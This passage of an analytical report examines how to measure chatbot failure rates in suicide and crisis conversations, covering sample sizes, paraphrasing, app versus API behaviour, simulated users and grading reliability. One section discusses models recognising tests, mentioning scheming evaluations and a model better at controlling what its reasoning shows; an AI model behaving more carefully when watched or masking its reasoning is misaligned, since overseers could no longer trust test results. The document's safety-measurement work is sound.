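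Comparing two versions of a chatbot requires even more scenarios. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. With separate random samples, the number of trials needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700.

If the tester ran each scenario 16 times and ρ were again 0.83, each version would need about 3,900 scenarios and 63,000 responses. That is only about 800 fewer scenarios than if the tester ran each one once.

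Running both versions on the same scenarios helps more. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that pairing reduces the variance of the difference when both models find the same prompts hard. Pairing doesn't help if the misses are pure chance. If the old version always misses the same 1% of triggers, and the new one fixes half of those misses without adding new ones, about 1,600 shared scenarios are enough to detect the improvement. If the new version instead fixes three-quarters of the old misses but adds one new miss for every three it fixes, the miss rate again falls to 0.5%, but the developer needs about 3,100 scenarios.

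### Rewording a message

Whether a rewording counts as new evidence depends on how much it changes the system's behaviour. The patient's race and gender made no statistically significant difference to ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently to seek care. In borderline cases, however, remarks from family or friends increased the share of responses that departed from the baseline advice, from 3.3% to 13.3%. The variants therefore helped measure the effect of such remarks but added little to estimates of the overall failure rate.

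More thorough rewording can have a much larger effect. Angell and colleagues tested 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, all ordinary rewordings rather than attempts to get around the models' safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. A typical paraphrase would change the probability less than the worst of 25. Direct sampling agreed with the importance-sampling estimates for the highest-risk paraphrases, but a probability of 1 in 8 million is too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

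A tester who ran the original request 10,000 times on Llama would almost certainly see no failures and could put an upper bound of 0.03% on that wording's failure rate. But suppose users chose among the 25 paraphrases equally often, and one failed a little over a quarter of the time while the other 24 never failed. The model would then fail 1.1% of the time, which no number of repeats of the original wording would reveal.

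Testers can include rewording in the variance formula. With k scenarios, v wordings of each and r runs of each wording, it becomes

σ_S²/k + σ_V²/(kv) + σ_R²/(kvr),

where the three variances describe differences between scenarios, between wordings of one scenario, and between runs of one wording. New scenarios reduce all three terms, while new wordings reduce the last two and repeats only the last. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applied similar reasoning to a multiple-choice exam on which differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Its planning method added new questions until it had used all 200, and only then added new wordings of the prompt.

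That order may not suit crisis messages. If rewording a hint of suicidal thinking changes the chance that the chatbot misses it as much as rewording did in the Llama example, a tester with a limited number of scenarios should use the remaining tests to try new wordings before repeating the same ones.

### When repeats are the right evidence

People who defend repeated tests reply that a single response to each message would miss failures that are rare but matter at scale. Angell and colleagues found such failures when they ran the same requests 10,000 times. The requests didn't change, so only the repeats could have revealed the extra failures.

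This reply is correct for individual messages. When a tester keeps the exact wording and the system the same, separate runs are independent trials of that message, so the rule of three applies to them.

One response to each of many randomly drawn triggers is enough, though, to estimate the overall miss rate. If a report gives both the number of scenarios and the number of runs, readers can judge what the test measures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* criticises one system card for counting flagged prompts instead of flagged responses. The test sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but readers couldn't work out the failure rate per response.

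### The forced answer format

Some published criticism of the ChatGPT Health study concerns its prompt format. The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information given, choose one of four urgency levels, state its confidence as a percentage, and not ask clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues defended the format as making scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that they had not tested other wordings of the template.

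OpenAI objected too. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." OpenAI told NBC News that ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations with follow-up questions, but also that it should refer users who express suicidal intent to 988. The objection is about how closely the test resembles real use, so it would apply equally to a study with 224 different scenarios.

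The study's best-known figure, that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies 52% of the time, is based on even less evidence than the headline result. It comes from 64 responses to four vignettes about two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Because the responses are clustered in only four vignettes, a 95% interval for the error rate on emergencies of this kind runs from 0% to 100%. The team later added four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including them would lower the error rate to 17%.

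Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the study's 60 vignettes to six leading models in several formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt. They did so 50% of the time when the vignettes read like a patient's message and the models could answer freely, and 21% of the time when the models got the same messages but had to reply with a single letter. All the free-text answers that counted as errors advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if a symptom or a home test got worse.

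The format matters, but its effect wasn't always in the same direction. In a separate asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Twenty-five runs per format were enough to show a difference in that case, but they don't show how often such differences occur in other cases.

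The critique has the same weakness as the original study because its emergency figures come from the same four vignettes. All eight errors with the original prompt came from one of them. Its main statistical tests also treat results for the same scenario as independent, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge and plan to correct. They tested models through a developer interface, not ChatGPT Health itself, so their results can't show whether the format affected the crisis banner.

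### What would settle the dispute

The dispute is about the size of ρ for crisis referral, and a developer could measure it. The developer would draw several thousand different triggers from real conversations, run each once and then rerun the ones that ended in a miss. If the overall miss rate is p, the chance that a missed trigger ends in another miss on an independent rerun is

p + ρ(1 − p),

which is almost exactly ρ when misses are rare.

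Suppose 3,000 triggers produce 30 misses. Rerunning each of those 30 ten times takes only 300 more responses. If about 3 of the 300 are misses, the original misses were mostly due to chance, and repeating an old scenario provides nearly as much evidence as testing a new one. If 240 are misses, ρ is about 0.8, and a test with a few dozen scenarios provides little evidence about the overall miss rate, however many times the tester runs them. Thirty misses would give only a rough estimate of ρ, but it would easily distinguish these two cases.

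The developer could also write ten new wordings of each missed trigger and run each once. If 80% of exact reruns fail but only 20% of the reworded versions do, the failures depend mostly on the wording, and a test set needs many wordings of each scenario. If 80% of both fail, rewording adds little information, and the money is better spent on new scenarios.

Outside testers can't sample real trigger messages, but they could do the same with simulated ones. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations across 77 model variants, an average of about 650 per variant. Rerunning the failed conversations would show how many independent trials those 650 are equivalent to. Ramaswamy and colleagues published the banner count for each vignette, which is enough to calculate an effective sample size. A developer could publish similar counts without revealing what any user wrote.

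## Whether the tested system behaves like the one people use

Even thousands of independent trials measure only the system that the tester ran. Researchers often send single messages directly to a model, without the instructions and safeguards that the public app adds. People sometimes use the app for hours at a stretch, and the company may replace the model a few weeks after the test. Some of these differences change the results a great deal, but for others there is still little evidence from crisis conversations.

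### The app and the programming interface

Companies can build another company's chatbot model into their products through an application programming interface (API), which leaves out most of what the model's maker adds to its own app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the app and the API give different responses. The team, which included McBain, reused his 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had graded by risk. In March 2026 they asked each of five models every question 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API, collecting 30,000 responses. A language model labelled responses as direct if they gave specific information that answered the question.

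Through the API, 77.4% of responses were direct, compared with 62.2% in the apps. For very-high-risk questions the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%, and for high-risk questions 80.1% and 48.4%. The counts for each question show how much the models differed:

| Model | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | High risk, API | High risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
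| Claude | 48.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 37.8% |

Claude and Grok gave 547 of the 743 direct answers to very-high-risk questions through the API. ChatGPT, by contrast, gave more direct answers to these questions in the app, with 35 there and one in 600 through the API. Gemini was also more direct in the app across all questions, with 76.7% of its responses direct there and 71.0% through the API. So what an app adds to a model doesn't always make it more cautious.

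The very-high-risk results depend mostly on three of the six questions, which received all but three of the 881 direct answers across both routes. Cantor and colleagues estimate that using the app multiplies the odds of a direct answer by 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.10. That interval looks too narrow, because their main statistical model assumes the app has the same effect on every question. For Claude, though, moving to the app cut direct answers to one high-risk question from 100 to 0 but left three others at 100.

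A direct answer can include a referral to help, so it isn't necessarily a miss. Among direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions, 67.5% also referred the user to a crisis service or a mental health professional (73.9% in the apps and 64.4% through the API). Combined with the rates of direct answers, these figures mean that 6.4% of app responses to such questions gave the information without a referral, compared with 17.8% of API responses. The referral figures don't give a miss rate, because they cover only direct answers and an indirect answer can also be a miss if it is a bare refusal.

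When a message stated suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly all 100 times through the API and never in the app. A deflection may still contain a helpline, but some questions call for a direct answer, so the more restrictive app was not obviously safer here.

The study shows that replies differ between the API and the apps, but not why. The researchers sent questions through the API with no system prompt and chose the setting that controls how random the wording is, while each company sets both for its own app. Anthropic and xAI publish their apps' system prompts, so a tester could add the published prompt to the API questions for Claude or Grok and see whether the replies start to match the app's. If they do, the prompt explains the gap, and other developers could copy the prompt. OpenAI and Meta haven't published theirs, so only they can run this comparison for their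 apps. Cantor and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers a stable way to test the consumer product at scale.

Until then, a good result in an app is weak evidence of how products that other companies build on the same model behave, including educational tools for children and video games for teenagers. Cantor and colleagues expect the rates for such products to fall between the app and API rates, depending on what the developer adds.

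### Testing the model without its safeguards

According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI runs its hard safety tests on the model alone to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour meets the company's standard.

Safeguards would also make the model's faults harder to measure. Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of failures, and one model fails on 10% of triggers while another fails on 1%. Without the safeguard, a tester needs about 100 triggers per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With it, the failure rates fall to 0.5% and 0.05%, and the tester needs about 2,100 per model.

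A model's test score can understate or overstate how safely ChatGPT responds to a user in crisis. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers flag as going against the model's safety training. By late October 2025, it was also sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the model that replies to someone in crisis may not be the one that was tested. Both measures should make ChatGPT safer than the score suggests. But ChatGPT also adds instructions and earlier context that the test may lack, and these could make its replies worse.

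Live experiments, in which some users get the new model, avoid this problem but are usually too small to detect rare failures. On OpenAI's hard test for self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 93.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 88.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), however, live experiments showed no increase in undesirable self-harm responses, and the company planned to investigate the disparity after launch. Perhaps the safeguards made up for the weaker model, or the cases it handled worse are very rare in real use.

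The experiment may also have been too small to detect an increase. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that such measurements have wide error bars. Williams and colleagues found about 5 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 in real use of a related model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 per 100,000, OpenAI would need about 1.6 million responses from each version. Without knowing the size of the experiment, readers can't tell how reassuring its result is.

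OpenAI could show what its safeguards contribute by running the same triggers on the model alone and on the whole product, and publishing both sets of results. It did part of this for GPT-6 Astra by running conversations about self-harm and violence with and without one safeguard layer.

### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges and could fail after many messages. It said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for several sectors, reports that Anthropic has described similar difficulties.

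Longer conversations would be more likely to contain a failure even if the model didn't get worse as they went on, because each reply is another chance to fail. The share of conversations with a failure also depends on whether the bad replies are spread out or bunched in a few conversations, so it can't be calculated from the failure rate per reply alone.

OpenAI's tests with simulated users show how large the difference can be. They measure the share of the chatbot's messages that follow its safety policy. On self-harm, OpenAI reported 91.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant, which means that 8.9% of messages broke the policy. If each conversation contained ten replies, the share of conversations with at least one such message could be anywhere in this range:

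| How the bad replies are spread | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|
| A few conversations in which every reply is bad | 8.9% |
| Independently across all replies | 61% |
| Never more than one per conversation | 89% |

One dangerous reply in ten still puts the user at risk, so the failure rate per conversation seems more important than the rate per reply. A developer needs both, along with the failure rate at each point in the conversation.

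The failure rate may also rise as the conversation goes on. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of first replies, 0.2% of second replies and so on, up to 5% of fiftieth replies. A tester who stopped after five replies would measure an average failure rate of 0.3%. Extrapolating from that rate, the tester would expect 14% of 50-reply conversations to contain a failure, when 73% actually would.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of hard long conversations. OpenAI based the set on real-world scenarios chosen because they were more likely to produce failures, so the failure rate of under 5% doesn't describe ordinary long conversations. It is also unclear whether the 95% is a share of replies or of conversations. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply. If this one did the same, the estimate means that over 95% of conversations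 ended with a safe reply, and earlier unsafe replies were not counted.

OpenAI's hard tests also typically use long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly. They show whether the new model can recover from the older model's mistakes, but not whether it would have made them itself. With a simulated user, the new model writes every reply, so the test can show how it starts to behave badly.

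Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied how individual parts of a response change over seven turns. Forty-three therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client made seven statements, each revealing one risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The therapists phrased the statements in their own words and labelled the model's 829 responses.

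The model nearly always expressed empathy, but it named a specific source of help in only 41% of responses and invited the user to keep talking in 14%. It was about a sixth as likely to offer that invitation by the seventh turn as on the first. For a client who disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance fell from about 5% to 0.8%. However, the odds that the model acknowledged risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns. A single score for the whole response could have hidden both trends.

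Judd and colleagues can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of higher risk, because every new turn also disclosed a new risk factor. The model may have withdrawn because the client seemed to be in more danger, and might not have withdrawn after seven turns about cooking. The researchers also tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors.

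*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model played users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Scores for concerning behaviour rose with the number of turns, most steeply for mania and psychosis, though in some conversations they rose and then fell. The researchers instructed the simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a failure, and each conversation ended once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. The rise therefore doesn't show how quickly ordinary conversations go wrong.

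A tester could isolate the effect of conversation length by placing the same trigger at the start, middle and end of otherwise harmless conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3%, the tester would need about 760 triggers at each position. Outsiders could do this through an API, but they would have to write or simulate the conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that about 67% of the public WildChat conversations it sampled had at most two user messages.

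### Warning signs from earlier conversations

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, a safeguard for messages whose significance depends on an earlier conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

In OpenAI's tests of hard cases that spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still fails. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a wrong note could affect several later conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference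 between responses with and without the notes.

Most outside tests can't detect any benefit from this safeguard. Cantor and colleagues ran each question in a fresh browser session and switched off memory where they could. This kept the trials independent, but it meant ChatGPT had no information about the user. To test the summaries, a researcher would need to use accounts with a history and compare the responses to the same request after a conversation about distress and after a neutral one.

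In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant over a much longer period, but they had built it themselves from an open model and a memory system. Each simulated user had 60 sessions, with a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety after the thirtieth. Afterwards, the assistant often recommended steps that the user wasn't ready for, especially when recovery had stalled. It rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it frequently left out things that clinicians expected, such as following up and planning next steps. A test that ended with the reply to the crisis message would have missed these problems.

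### Simulated users and real ones

Testers can't ethically put people in crisis in front of an unproven chatbot, so most tests of long conversations use simulated users. The most direct comparisons with real people come from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

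*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

An overly cooperative simulated user could make a chatbot look much safer in a crisis than it is. Suppose a chatbot asks distressed users about suicidal thoughts, and misses 1% of those who admit to them and 40% of those who deny them. If 30% of real users deny them, the chatbot misses 12.7% overall. If only 5% of simulated users deny them, the miss rate in the test is about 3%.

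Evidence from mental health conversations is more encouraging, but it covers only how realistic the text seems. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate the realism of 488 exchanges. The clinicians thought 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial. In *MindEval*, a test of therapy conversations, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) also compared their simulated patients' messages with text written by people. Such checks can catch obvious faults, like the long, polite messages that Belli and colleagues had to correct. But even if every message in a test sounds genuine, the mix of messages can differ from real use, for example because too few of the test's users hide their intentions.

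Min and colleagues built their simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 volunteers. Reviewers who didn't know which messages were real judged 87.9% of the simulated ones and 88.0% of the real ones to be faithful to the persona. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the true difference could still be seven points in either direction. The comparison covered everyday messages, while the crises came from scripts that the researchers developed with mental health professionals. The study therefore offers little evidence that simulated users behave realistically in a crisis.

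Some simulations are deliberately harder for the chatbot than real conversations. OpenAI describes its simulated users as realistic but adversarial, and those in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues also tried to provoke failures. Adversarial simulated users raise measured failure rates and overly cooperative ones lower them, but nobody has published enough to show which effect is larger in crisis conversations.

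A chatbot company could check whether simulated users produce realistic results by taking a sample of real conversations that contain triggers, running simulated users in similar situations against the same version of the model, and comparing the rates and kinds of misses. If both matched, outside testers could use the same simulator with more confidence. Until then, simulated users are better for finding faults than for estimating how often real users meet them.

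### Whether models recognise a test

A model may respond more carefully when it detects that it is being tested, which would make the measured miss rate too low. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of model behavior.

To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of real conversations that OpenAI had replayed with a model writing a new final reply. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

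Those six groups covered coding, mathematics, other question answering, and attempts to catch a model cheating or scheming, but none concerned mental health. GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise tests mainly by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. A fixed template like the one in the ChatGPT Health study, in which the chatbot must choose one of four urgency levels, would probably be easy to recognise. OpenAI says many of its own tests avoid this problem because they come from real conversations.

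A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test of its behaviour in 0.018% of real conversations, 1.2% of tests for cheating and 26.8% of tests for scheming. It never did so in the mathematics and coding tests, though it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

The only direct evidence from mental health conversations comes from Weilnhammer and colleagues, who found no case in 810 conversations where a chatbot recognised that it was being audited. If the conversations were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such recognition would be about 0.4%. This covers only recognition that the researchers could detect, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than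 its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning shows.

For crisis referral, recognizing a test matters only if it changes the model's response. An experiment could check this by keeping the conversation the same and changing only a line in the system prompt, which would describe the session as either a safety test or live use. Comparing an exam-style test with a natural conversation wouldn't settle the question, because the format can affect the response in other ways. If the model misses 2% of triggers when told the session is live and 1% when told it is a test, about 2,300 triggers in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the explicit statement made no difference, subtler clues would probably matter little, provided the model treated the statement as true.

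### Updates

A measured miss rate applies to one version of a system, and versions change quickly. Cantor and colleagues tested ChatGPT in March 2026, when it ran GPT-5.3. By May, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model, and the results were published in October. The researchers warn that web apps change often and without notice, and that their results may be out of date.

A model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. OpenAI tested the August 15 and October 3, 2025, versions of GPT-5 on requests for self-harm instructions. The earlier version produced disallowed content in 19.5% of responses, and the later one in 11.0%.

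Later versions aren't always better. These are the rates of unsafe responses on OpenAI's hard self-harm test for four successive Instant models:

| Model | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 12.2% |

Software engineers guard against such reversals with regression testing, rerunning a stored set of cases on every new version to check that what used to work still does. When developers fix a failure, they add it to the set. OpenAI used this method to check Astra against known ways of getting around its safety training, and a developer could do the same with crisis messages that a chatbot has missed.

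When both versions answer the same cases, a change shows up only in the cases where one passes and the other fails. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, using McNemar's test to check whether new failures outnumbered new successes by more than chance would explain. Suppose that, out of 1,000 conversations, 40 newly failed and 34 newly passed. The failure rate would rise from 11.6% to 12.2%, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Based on its test, OpenAI treated the two models as comparable.

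Comparing each version only with the one before can let small losses in safety build up. GPT-5.5 Instant was about as safe as its predecessor on this test, but its failure rate was nearly twice that of GPT-5.2 Instant. A developer would notice the increase by comparing every release with the best earlier version or with a fixed limit.

Because developers tune their models to a stored set of triggers, they also need fresh ones to estimate a new version's miss rate. If the target is one miss in 1,000, each release must handle about 3,000 new triggers without a miss. Developers could get these by replaying recent conversations through the unreleased model, if they can find enough triggers in their traffic.

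Outsiders often don't know when a product has changed, but they can watch for changes by repeating the same test. Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot the same 100 messages every day, and it usually misses 5% of them. An alarm set to go off at 11 or more misses in a day would go off by chance at most about once every three months. If an update raised the miss rate to 15%, the alarm would have a 90% chance of going off on the first day.

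## What counts as a correct response and how far the grading can be trusted

A miss rate depends on which responses count as misses, and testers define a miss differently. They also disagree about how far to trust the judge, usually a language model, that applies the definition. Every judge makes mistakes, and when real misses are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them.

### Competing definitions

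Under the simplest definition, a response is correct if the chatbot refuses a dangerous request. This works for requests for self-harm instructions, but many people in crisis never make such a request, and a bare refusal doesn't help them. In *DistressBench*, a test from the company Scale AI (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in up to 7.5% of conversations when accessed through a developer interface. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's distress escalated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusal would count every blank reply as correct. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter behind the blank replies belonged to Anthropic or to the service that connected them to the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it.

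Other testers check whether the reply recognises the user's distress, names a crisis line, or stays engaged while encouraging the user to find human help. OpenAI's sample reply to a frightened user with delusions, published in October 2025, does all three. It offers a calming exercise, suggests talking to a professional or a friend, gives the 988 number, and asks what feels most frightening.

The choice of definition can change the result enormously. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians grade 90 conversations from an early version of VERA-MH, the test in which language models play users at various levels of suicide risk. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each kind of failure, this is the share of the clinicians' 270 ratings that recorded it:

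| What the chatbot failed to do | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Notice signs of risk | 1.5% |
| Give a specific, valid crisis line open at all hours | 15.2% |
| Ask whether the user was suicidal or currently safe | 53.3% |

Some of the simulated users were at no risk, so the rates among at-risk users would be somewhat higher. Even so, the same chatbots look very reliable by the first standard but fail about half the time by the last.

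### The 35% figure from DistressBench

Rein and colleagues built the most detailed test of these differences. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply gives the 988 number, and a clinician weighted each criterion by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more. The researchers ran 25 models three times each, and a panel of three language models graded the replies by majority vote.

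The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Models did best on the criteria about what to avoid. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria about not moralising and 94.5% of those about avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% of those about pointing to resources and 46.0% of those about calming the situation. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the Seattle company Mpathic found a similar pattern in 300 role plays by 50 clinicians. According to GeekWire, the models generally avoided harm and often recognised distress, but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate.

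In the best-known DistressBench result, models recognised a crisis but failed to act on it 35.3% of the time. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, said the study showed that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, went further, reporting that in about 35% of test conversations the models recognised that a user was suicidal but did not direct them to a hotline.

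A conversation counts towards the 35.3% if the final reply missed at least one of the resource steps that the clinician had listed, even if it gave a crisis line. The percentage is based only on conversations in which the model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, which were about 68% of those where the measure applies. The model therefore recognised the crisis but missed a resource step in 24% of all conversations where the measure applies.

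Rein and colleagues read 200 of the failing conversations to see what they contained. A language model did the first coding, and one of the researchers checked 20 of them. Applying the results to the full 35.3% gives a rough failure rate for each possible definition:

| What counts as a failure | Share of conversations where the model recognised the crisis |
|---|---|
| Final reply misses any listed resource step | 35.3% |
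| Final reply names no crisis line or emergency service | 15% |
| No reply names a crisis line or emergency service | 8% |
| Final reply suggests no human help of any kind | 6% |
| No reply suggests human help of any kind | 2% |

The lower rows assume that the other 64.7% of conversations contained no such failures, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The last row depends on just 11 conversations. Even so, from the same replies, a developer could honestly report a failure rate of 2% and a critic 35%.

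### When a referral feels like dismissal

A stricter requirement to give a crisis line could also make some replies worse. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, describe "hard stops", where a chatbot refers the user to a hotline and ends the discussion. They accept that such referrals may help, but say they may also be a missed opportunity. Someone who has finally told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts may take a stock sentence and a phone number as a sign that it doesn't want to hear more. They raise this as a concern but did not measure how people react.

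The two tests treat repetition differently. DistressBench grades only the final reply, because that is the one the user is left with. Of the 200 conversations, 120 were longer, and in 25 of those the model suggested human help earlier but not in its final reply, so the earlier suggestion earned no credit. A developer who trained a model to score well would have it repeat the crisis line in every message. VERA-MH marks down repetitive, robotic replies and resources given in an overwhelming way, but it rates both faults as having little potential for harm, while it rates leaving out a crisis line the user needs as having high potential for harm.

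DistressBench also tends to favour long replies, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. They think the adjustment goes too far, since including a crisis line or safety plan makes a reply longer. But a person in crisis may not read 747 words, and none of the test's criteria account for that.

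### How far clinicians agree

If clinicians agreed about what a good reply looks like, testers could adopt their standard. OpenAI's clinicians gave the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, on 71% to 77% of responses. That sounds moderately high, but two people who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

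Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the clinicians approved half of the responses, chance agreement would be 50%, and the observed agreement of 71% to 77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI described the agreement as fair but did not give the approval rate.

Three clinicians graded a sample of DistressBench replies and made 2,908 judgements each, with a kappa of 0.64. They agreed most closely about whether a reply contained specific content, such as resources (kappa 0.77). They agreed less about whether it recognised distress (0.33), apparently because the instructions didn't settle whether a reply had to name the danger or could show recognition by acting on it. They agreed little more than chance would produce on whether they would send a reply (about 0.05).

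So clinicians can reliably check whether a reply contains a crisis line, but these three hardly agreed on whether the reply was good enough to send. A test can therefore be graded very consistently and still measure something that clinicians don't regard as adequate care. The clinicians' own scores were only weakly connected to whether they would send a reply. Replies they would send averaged 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't.

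Bentley and colleagues got more consistent overall ratings by training the clinicians and giving them a detailed form. Six clinicians took part, and three independently rated each of the 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. All three gave the same rating 74.7% of the time. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and discussed their consistency after every 30 conversations, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

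### How well model judges match people

A language model using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Alpha was 0.81 with GPT-4o as the judge, and between 0.77 and 0.82 across four judges. But the judges caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings where most clinicians saw high potential for harm. In about 6% of the comparisons where an individual clinician had considered the behaviour safe, GPT-4o rated it as having high potential for harm.

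Cantor and colleagues chose a narrower question, whether a reply directly answered the user. GPT-4o mini matched human coders on 289 of 300 responses (96.3%), with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement was lowest in the high-risk category, at 54 of 60. The narrow question is easier to grade but leaves out much of what matters. If someone with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, a caring reply with a crisis line counts as direct, and a refusal that mentions a helpline directory counts as not direct.

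Judges can also be consistently too lenient. McBain and colleagues asked three 2024 models to rate 48 replies to people with suicidal thoughts on a scale from −3 to 3. The models' ratings correlated closely with those of suicide experts (0.81 to 0.96) but averaged 0.6 to 0.9 points higher. Newer models may be stricter, but a high correlation alone doesn't show that a judge applies the right pass mark.

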